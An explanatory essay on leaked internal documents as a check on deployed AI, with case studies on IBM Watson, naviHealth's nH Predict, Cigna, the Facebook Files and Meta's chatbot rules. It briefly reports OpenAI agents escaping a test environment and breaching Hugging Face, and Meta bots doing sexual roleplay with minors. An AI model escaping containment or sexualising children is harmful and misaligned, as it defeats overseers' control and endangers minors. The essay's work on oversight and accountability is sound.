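# Leaked Internal Documents as a Check on Deployed AI Systems

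## What counts as a leak, and when does it act as oversight?

A leak is the unauthorised release of an organisation's internal documents or data to outsiders. Well-known leaks about artificial intelligence include slides in which IBM staff described faults in the company's Watson system for cancer care, and the Facebook Files, which contained the social network's internal research. Oversight here means checking from outside whether a system in use is safe and does what its maker promises. Leaks matter to oversight because the company that runs an AI system holds most of the evidence about how it behaves.

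A person who asks a chatbot a question sees one answer, while the company can see millions, along with its own test results, user complaints and the rules it gave the staff who trained the model. Meta's rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages, according to a Reuters report that Global News carried. A parent who saw an alarming reply on a child's screen could not have told whether it broke those rules or followed them.

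Companies publish some of this material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average was a little over 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop may partly reflect changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the criteria and added new companies in between. The low average itself is harder to attribute to those changes, and the use and impact of models after release were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published test results rarely let a reader tell under what exact conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings.

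Outsiders can still put questions to a system and study the outputs, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, and that an advantage of the method is that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) also argue for access to the model's inner workings and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

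Who is right seems to depend on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could access. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than inside access. When the task was to catch a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another, inside access was decisive. Both experiments used small models trained for the purpose, so the numbers will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Still, patient testing from outside can establish a good deal about what a system does, though not what the company knew, when it knew it or what its managers decided, all of which internal documents record.

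### Leaks and their relatives

A leak requires the material itself to get out without the organisation's permission. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an official or the public, with or without documents. Some acts are both leaking and whistleblowing, but an engineer who tells her manager that a colleague rigged a test is a whistleblower who has leaked nothing. Few people would call it whistleblowing if an employee leaked a product plan to a reporter out of spite.

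Insider testimony is what current or former staff say, often anonymously, without showing the documents themselves. Much recent news about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, relies on such testimony. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a story in Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Readers of such a story have to trust the reporter's judgement of the sources, whereas if a newspaper prints a document, other people can check its wording and date.

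In accidental exposure, internal material becomes public by mistake, for example through an unsecured server or a failed redaction. In compelled disclosure, a company must legally hand over material in response to a subpoena, a regulator's demand, or discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents). The same memo could leave the company by any of these routes. The route affects which other pages come out with it, because a leaker picks the pages that worry her, while a court order applies to all the pages its wording covers, including routine ones.

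Three official channels are supposed to make leaks unnecessary. An audit is a planned examination of a system or company by someone outside the team responsible for it, against stated criteria. The auditor agrees a scope, looks at records and systems, interviews staff and reports whether the company meets the criteria. Outside auditors of frontier companies generally need the company's consent, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. That influence is a live dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed the editorial independence of outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. (This too is insider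 testimony.)

In an inspection, an official examines premises or records under legal powers, so the company's consent matters much less. In an incident report, the company itself tells an authority that its system caused or nearly caused harm. How much such reports reveal depends on the legal definition of an incident. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, requires them to report only "critical safety incidents", a term it ties narrowly to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues describe an event that fell outside this definition and triggered no mandatory report, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the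 main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from what they wrote.

### From record to response

A leak requires someone inside to have written a problem down, in a test report, a log or a memo. If nobody measures the problem, or staff only discuss it aloud, there is nothing to copy and an insider can at best offer testimony.

Next, a person with access has to copy the record and pass it on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large models. Fear is also a major deterrent. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers from cases between 1978 and 2020, in 15 industries. Half of them first reported to someone inside the organisation,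 but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it, so an outside disclosure often comes after an internal attempt. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. The sample comes from lists of famous cases and includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others stayed quiet, and those people may well have had stronger reasons for silence.

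The journalist or official who receives the document then has to authenticate it. That can mean asking who could have had access, comparing dates and formatting with known material, and looking for a second source. In January 2026, this kind of checking exposed a fake. An anonymous Reddit user, claiming to be a developer at a food delivery company, accused the company of using a "desperation score" to manipulate drivers' pay. The post drew over 87,000 upvotes, PR Daily reported, and the user supported it with an 18-page "internal" document and what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts how the journalist Casey Newton found that the evidence was AI-generated. Easy forgery also harms honest leakers, because reporters have to do more checking before they can trust a genuine file and may not have time.

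Reporters usually ask the company to comment on the material before they publish. Meta confirmed that its chatbot rules were authentic and said it was revising them, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety*. A company can also deny everything, and sometimes the denial is correct. DoorDash's chief executive publicly rejected the allegations in the Reddit post, even though it had not named the company, as Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) describes. Other companies decline to comment or send a lawyer's letter, which may be enough to stop a small outlet from publishing. An editor can also decide that a story based on a genuine document is too thin, too technical or too risky to run.

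Authorities don't have to respond to a published leak. An insider who goes straight to an official may also get no response, because the tip joins a queue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a large whistleblower programme for finance, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, according to agency figures cited by Beri and Baker. The number of awards is a poor measure of how many tips were useful, since an award depends on a penalty at the end of a case. But Beri and Baker also cite critics who say that a team of 30 to 50 people is too small to sift that many tips.

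### The two tests

A document can pass through all of these steps and still reveal nothing that an official channel had missed. Whether a leak acted as oversight depends on whether the problem was already public and whether any auditor or regulator already had the evidence.

For the first test, "public" should mean that people could already find a specific account of the same fault in the same system. General worry about a technology is not enough. Suppose users had already posted screenshots of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. A leaked memo about that advice would not reveal the fault, though it could well reveal that the company knew about it.

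The second test is harder to apply, because auditors and officials often hold evidence in confidence. Outsiders cannot always find out even how official testing works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Often anyone checking can establish only that there is no sign a regulator had the evidence, and a later court filing may overturn even that. Public incident databases can also mislead. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) looks official because it is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, but it rests on a Business Insider story about what contractors said they had read. Such an entry reflects insider testimony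 and does not show that an authority knew first.

If the answer to both questions is no, the leak detected something that the official channels had not. If a regulator already had the evidence and the public did not, the leak informed people and perhaps embarrassed a slow regulator, but the problem had already been detected. If the problem was public but the proof was not, a leak can turn a suspicion into evidence that a court or an agency can use.

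### Two exposures that nobody intended

In an accidental exposure, nobody has decided that a particular document ought to be public, and this affects what comes out. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them. The software behind the company's website made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune contacted it, and blamed "human error". Many of the files were discarded images, banners and logos, which is about what one would expect, since a company does not keep records such as incident logs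 in its website software.

One file did concern safety. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the file, a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic had written that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and was an early sign of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company then confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers.

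On the first test, the exposure revealed something new. The general worry was already public, as OpenAI had rated its own GPT-5.3-Codex "high capability" for cybersecurity tasks that February, but this model and this warning were not. On the second test, Nolan names no auditor or regulator who had seen the warning, so it is unclear whether any had. The larger reservation is that Anthropic had drafted the text for publication, including a plan to give cyber defenders a head start. The exposure released early a warning that the company apparently meant to give, and revealed no hidden fault. Days later, Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). This second lapse is evidence of how carefully the company handles its own files more than of any harm from its models.

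Scale AI, a firm that hires contractors to produce training material for AI developers, accidentally exposed confidential files in 2025. Business Insider found that it ran projects for major clients through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. At least seven confidential manuals dealt with weaknesses in Bard, then Google's chatbot, such as its difficulty with complex questions. Other files held labelled audio clips for Meta's speech training and 700 prompts for a project at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

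Very little of this concerned the safety of an AI system in use. Bard's trouble with complex questions was a quality problem that any user could have discovered by asking one. The contractors had the clearest grievance, because strangers could see their addresses and ratings. The editable files are more worrying, since an outsider could perhaps have changed the instructions that contractors followed, but Ticong reports no case of it. The episode mainly revealed Scale's own carelessness, and its contractors, who called the system "incredibly janky", had been working with it all along.

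## What did leaks reveal about AI in health care?

### Watson for Oncology

The slides that leaked from IBM, unlike the files that Scale AI left open, concerned a product that doctors were already using with patients. Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. After a nurse or doctor typed in a patient's details, the software listed its recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red, and attached relevant journal articles. By July 2018, IBM claimed that the product had been used at 230 hospitals and with more than 84,000 patients, according to Healthcare Dive.

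Watson's advice came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital that had agreed in 2012 to train the system, though the articles made it easy to think that Watson had worked it out by reading the medical literature. STAT, a health news site, published details of the training in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), for which its reporters saw parts of two slide presentations. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had given the presentations in June and July 2017, and the slides had circulated widely among the division's managers.

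According to the July slides, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer. They used "synthetic" cases, in which they made up a patient and chose a treatment, and the software learned to reproduce their choices. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many would be enough.

Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the developers had started with real patients' histories in 2014, and that IBM then preferred invented cases, partly because old records do not reflect the newest standards of care. Some outside experts thought this method could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. But software trained this way learns the preferences of the doctors who wrote the answers, and it cannot detect when patients live longer on some other treatment. According to Norden's slides, the hospital's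 recommendations sometimes departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which doctors often consult.

The worst example in the slides involved a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. The hospital said it believed the case was a system test, not a real patient. STAT's reporters found no mention in the slides of anyone harmed by the advice. Healthcare Dive restated this as no patients having died, which goes further than the evidence because the reporters had seen only parts of two presentations.

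The slides also recorded customer feedback. A doctor at Jupiter, a Florida hospital, had told IBM executives that the hospital bought Watson "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. In June 2017, the month of the first presentation, the general manager of Watson Health told STAT that physicians liked the product so much they would revolt if they lost it. In the spring of 2018, an IBM senior vice president was still saying publicly that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients.

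IBM's main public evidence for the product was a set of "concordance" studies, which compared Watson's choices with those of oncologists for the same patients. In one of the presentations, Norden told colleagues that the design of these studies made "negative findings unlikely". He also warned them that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" when IBM was already selling Watson around the world. A few weeks after leaving the company, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson, and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The two positions don't contradict each other, but his parachute remark gave no sign of the worry he had expressed inside IBM.

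### What was already known about Watson

The parachute remark comes from STAT's first investigation of Watson, which appeared in September 2017 and also ran as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Much of the problem was therefore public ten months before the slides. Doctors outside the United States had complained that the advice favoured American patients and methods. In an unpublished Danish study, local oncologists agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it, although agreement elsewhere reached 96% for some cancers. A South Korean surgeon said Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and support the choice with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

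The 2017 story also explained that Watson's advice rested entirely on the judgement of doctors at one hospital. But its account of the training data was wrong, or at least is hard to reconcile with the slides. The reporters had sat in while three oncologists and five IBM engineers trained Watson on bladder cancer, and they wrote that later sessions would use real patients' cases. Even so, they apparently did not learn how much of the training relied on invented patients. The story also did not include the bleeding patient or any evidence that managers had seen examples of unsafe advice.

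On the first test, then, the general fault was public, but not its more dangerous part. The Danish hospital had shown how much a customer could learn without a leak by running the product on its own cases. After the slides came out, Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* advised other hospitals to ask for a similar demonstration before buying. Such a trial would have shown them how often Watson disagreed with their doctors, but not that IBM's managers had heard the same complaints from other customers.

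Auditors had examined a different Watson project. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system it was building with IBM's technology. In February 2017, The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that auditors had found the hospital skirting the University of Texas System's purchasing rules. The auditors examined contracts, including six worth a total of $51.4 million that were awarded without competition. According to CIO, a trade magazine, they expressly gave no opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately.

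*4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, mentions that the system's lung cancer recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time. The auditors got that number from staff interviews and had not tested it. The Houston system was not in clinical use, and IBM described it as separate from Watson for Oncology, so even an excellent audit of it would not have caught Watson for Oncology's advice about bevacizumab. A South Korean researcher quoted in Scientific American said that regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial before IBM could sell Watson for Oncology. There is no sign that any official body had the evidence in the slides.

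### nH Predict and the 1% target

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a fixed monthly payment for each member and must cover at least what the public programme covers. The insurer can keep part of what it does not spend on care, and recovering from a stroke or an operation in a nursing home is expensive. The average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

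Many insurers hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage this stage of care. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at STAT, watched a case manager use it for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The case manager entered his diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The software compared him with similar people in a database of six million past patients and, within minutes, estimated that he would need to stay 17 days.

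Such an estimate is more accurate for a group than for any one patient in it. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, pointed out to the reporters that a patient's condition often changes suddenly, so nobody can know at admission how the recovery will go. Patients sicker than the average for their comparison group will tend to need more time than the software allots. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician, noted that people also leave nursing homes because they have run out of money or have relatives at home to help, and an algorithm that learns from past stays will treat those departures as recoveries. NaviHealth could not point to a peer-reviewed study of how accurate its predictions were.

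These weaknesses would do little damage if staff treated the number as a rough guide. NaviHealth has always said that they do, and a spokesperson repeated this in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, calling the predictions "estimates only". Leaked material was important because the dispute was about what managers told their staff, which outside testing of the software could not settle.

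In internal messages from 2021 that Ross and Herman reviewed, naviHealth employees complained that more senior reviewers were overruling them and ending payment for seriously ill patients. Two of the patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. "It's still happening," one employee wrote. A supervisor conceded that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told staff to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later told the reporters that the company was not aware of these complaints. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that it was hard to tell whether the denials had broken Medicare's rules without the full details.

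Several former employees said they found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. According to documents that Ross and Herman published in November 2023, one case manager's written goals for 2022 required keeping patients' total days in nursing homes less than 3% above the algorithm's projections. For 2023 the limit was less than 1%, and a presentation to a larger group of employees included the same figure.

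The company calculated the target across all of a case manager's patients. Suppose the algorithm predicted ten days for each of ten patients, or 100 days in total. The case manager would meet the target if their stays totaled no more than 101 days. If one patient developed pneumonia and stayed 15 days, the other nine could stay no more than 86 days in total, instead of the 90 predicted for them. The tightening from 3% to 1% may have been smaller than it looks, though, because the 2023 figure included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, and these lower the total. The 2022 document did not mention short stays.

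NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several performance measures and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients' care. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A physician reviewer made the final decision to stop payment, but case managers assembled the records and decided whether to argue for more time. Former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, who spoke under her own name, said naviHealth had dismissed her for failing to meet her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which makes her case less clear. A training document is stronger evidence. If a nursing home objected that a patient was not safe to leave, staff were to cite the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

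### How much of this was new?

The series won several awards, but the organisers' descriptions overstate how much came from leaks. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* credits the first story with uncovering "the very existence of the algorithm", but naviHealth had been selling its predictions to insurers for years, and lawyers for patients had found nH Predict reports in the files of individual appeals. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, had received a prediction of 16.6 days in 2019, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The investigation began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, not from someone inside an insurer, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*.

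Patients, their lawyers and nursing homes could therefore see that payments tended to stop when the predicted stay ended, but not why. The insurer said a doctor had made an independent decision each time. Ross and Herman's documents from inside naviHealth undermined that claim by showing that managers measured staff against the prediction.

Officials also knew about part of the problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. About 13% of the refused requests for prior authorisation, meaning approval in advance, had met Medicare's rules, and requests for care in nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals were among the most likely to be wrongly refused. In December 2022, three months before the first STAT story, the agency that runs Medicare proposed limits on insurers' use of their own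 criteria. The final rule, issued in April 2023 and effective the following January, required insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. Goldsmith Awards says that the series prompted regulators to issue new rules, but this is doubtful for the proposal, which came before the series, and the 1% target did not become public until seven months after the final rule.

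On the second test, the inspector general had already found that insurers were wrongly refusing care. Neither that review nor the new rule indicates that anyone in government knew about the performance targets. The leak therefore added a likely explanation for a pattern that officials had noticed from outside.

### The official trail

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry on 17 May 2023, two months after the first story and before the two stories that relied most on naviHealth's internal documents. It obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff published the results in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

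The figures in it were new even to regulators, who did not collect denial rates by type of care. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (recovery in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Pandemic rules complicate comparisons with 2020, but the rate was even lower in 2019, at 8.7%. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so the overall number that insurers had to publish did not show the change. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare.

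These numbers fall well short of confirming that nH Predict was denying care, because the Senate staff did not separate refusals that followed an algorithm's advice from refusals that a human reviewer would have made anyway. The staff called the data troubling "regardless of whether" predictive technology or human discretion lay behind the decisions. One internal document described a care coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

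The documents contain stronger evidence linking a different automated tool to refusals. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested an "auto authorization model", which sorted requests into those it could approve at once and those that needed a human reviewer. Minutes of a committee meeting recorded faster handling and more refusals. The company said the reviewers had found evidence against the requests that the original reviews had missed. The Senate staff noted that clinicians still made the refusals, but at a higher rate with the technology than without it.

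The leaked 1% target also concerned something different from the denial rates the Senate counted. The target was for how long patients stayed in a nursing home, while the denial rates covered requests for advance approval, including requests to enter a facility in the first place. A company could tighten both for the same financial reason, and perhaps UnitedHealth did, but a rise in refused admissions does not corroborate a claim about shortened stays. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites Ross and Herman's reporting for the target and no company document that it obtained itself. The one nH Predict report it describes predicts a stay of 16.6 days for a patient admitted in June 2019, so it appears to be Frances Walter's report again.

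The same inquiry found information that no one had leaked. In a 2019 presentation, CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in a year by denying requests for inpatient care to its Medicare Advantage members. In 2022 it set aside a plan to require fewer approvals because the change would have reduced its savings. STAT's sources worked with naviHealth and could hardly have supplied a rival insurer's records, but the subcommittee could ask all three companies the same questions.

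In November 2023, the day STAT published the 1% target, the estates of two patients filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint included a disputed claim that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go forward, and a discovery order followed in March 2026. The order does not settle whether the algorithm caused wrongful denials, but internal records could eventually show how often reviewers departed from the prediction and what happened to staff who asked them to.

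In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published new data which, like the Senate's figures, cover refused admissions. If an insurer approves a patient's nursing home stay and then stops paying after 17 days, the data would not count that as a refusal. Three years after the leak, the official evidence that insurers refuse patients admission to such facilities is much stronger, but the specific accusation about nH Predict still rests mainly on the leaked documents, the former employees' accounts and the records of individual appeals.

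### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica described a simpler system at another insurer, Cigna. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of conditions for which it covers the treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can reject it along with many others without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

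Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment to doctors for common, low-cost procedures, and that no patient goes without care because of it, since the review takes place after treatment. That timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict, where a denial could send someone home from a nursing home too early, but it is a weaker defense when the patient then receives the bill. PxDx is also closer to a matching rule than to a prediction, so whether it counts as AI is debatable. But the Cigna documents, unlike the naviHealth ones, included a direct measure of the human review, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to have considered an individual case.

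## What did leaks reveal about social media algorithms and chatbots?

### The Facebook Files

Facebook recorded far more about its own systems than Cigna, which tracked how long its doctors spent on a claim. Facebook's researchers surveyed users, ran experiments on the news feed and posted the results on an internal network that thousands of colleagues could read. Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of this material before she left the company in May 2021. She gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its Facebook Files series that September. Her lawyers also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that Facebook had misled investors, and sent redacted copies of the documents to Congress. A group of other news organisations then obtained the redacted copies.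 Facebook renamed itself Meta in October.

One set of leaked documents showed how Facebook chose what to show people. For every post that might appear in someone's feed, software predicted how likely that person was to like, comment on or share it. The software multiplied each probability by a number of points and added the results, and posts with higher totals generally appeared nearer the top. In January 2018 Facebook changed the points to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, 2021) reported that after the change a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

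Suppose the software gave a holiday photo an 80% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment. The photo would score 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. A post insulting a political party, with a 10% chance of each, would score 0.1 + 3, or 3.1. Long comments earned the same points even if they were angry.

Facebook's data scientists noticed the consequences, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company they had changed what they posted to be seen, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Staff proposed removing the extra weight for posts that the software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health topics in the spring of 2020, but according to an internal memo, chief executive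 Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if that meant fewer interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

Zuckerberg had announced the 2018 change publicly, and publishers soon suspected that it rewarded anger. Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, reported as much in March 2019, using public engagement data. Only the documents could show the points, the staff's diagnosis and the fix that managers had limited. They are weaker evidence of how the ranking affected people's opinions. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues, later tested part of this with Meta's cooperation. The researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw less material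 from untrustworthy sources, as the data scientists would have expected, but did not become measurably less polarised.

In *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (2021), Horwitz used leaked documents to describe cross-check, a Facebook programme that treated prominent accounts differently. Facebook had told users that the same rules applied to everyone, but an internal review in 2019 concluded, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Facebook usually took down an ordinary user's post quickly if it appeared to break a rule. If the account was on the cross-check list, the post stayed up until better-trained staff had looked at it, and often nobody did. Some accounts were exempt from enforcement altogether. By 2020 the list covered at least 5.8 million accounts, partly because employees in many departments could add names to it. In 2019 the footballer Neymar, who denied a rape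 accusation, posted nude pictures of his accuser, and about 56 million people saw them before Facebook removed them.

Outsiders knew that cross-check existed because Facebook had described it in a 2018 blog post, after a British television documentary raised the subject. They did not know how large it was or how often the second review never took place. The Oversight Board, a panel that Facebook funds to review its moderation decisions, had asked about the programme while considering Donald Trump's suspension. Facebook answered that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and the board had no way to check this against internal records. After the leak, the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

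The third story was *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, by Georgia Wells, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman (2021). Researchers at Facebook, which owns Instagram, had used focus groups, diary studies and surveys to find out how the app affected teenagers. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse. Some of the teenagers surveyed said they had thought about suicide, and 13% of that group in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts back to Instagram. The company disputed the Journal's reading of the research, and surveys of this kind show only what teenagers believe caused their feelings.

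Here too, people had suspected harm years before the leak. In 2017 the Royal Society for Public Health, a British charity, surveyed nearly 1,500 people aged 14 to 24 and ranked Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health. Few people outside Facebook knew that the company's own research had found similar complaints. In August 2021, a month before the story, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for internal research on children's mental health, and the company's reply left these studies out. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess such risks, did not yet exist. This is probably the clearest case in the Facebook Files on the second test, because officials had asked for the evidence and not received it.

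Two weeks after the story, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In November 2021, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about the company's research. Meta later restricted some of its internal research, which could leave future whistleblowers with less evidence to leak.

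### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's rulebook for its AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. He explained that Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the bots. It gave sample prompts and replies, with notes on which were acceptable. A permission in such a document matters more than one bad reply because it can affect how the company trains all its bots.

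The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to describe a child's attractiveness, and one approved example was a compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but left unclear what it could say about older teenagers. A bot could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people and, if it added a disclaimer, a false article about a living person's health. According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

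According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed bots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent.

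Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Perhaps none of the people who signed off had read all 200 pages closely, which would itself be a serious failure. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the updated rules, so outsiders could not verify the correction.

The behaviour was already public when the standards leaked. In April 2025 Horwitz, then at the Wall Street Journal, had reported that Meta's bots would engage in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors, based on hundreds of test conversations the newspaper held with the bots. Fast Company had also found sexually suggestive bots that resembled children. The leaked standards showed that Meta had approved at least some of this behaviour in writing, and there is no sign that a regulator had seen the standards before the leak.

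The day after the Reuters story, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and demanded drafts of the standards and the names of the people responsible, and Blackburn also called for an investigation. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general cited the standards in a letter to Meta and other AI companies and warned them, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

The standards did not show who had decided to give minors access to companion chatbots. Internal documents filed in a New Mexico lawsuit gave a partial answer five months later. They indicated that Zuckerberg had approved that access although safety staff warned that the bots were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state had obtained the documents through discovery, as Storyboard18 noted, so this was compelled disclosure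 and not a second leak.

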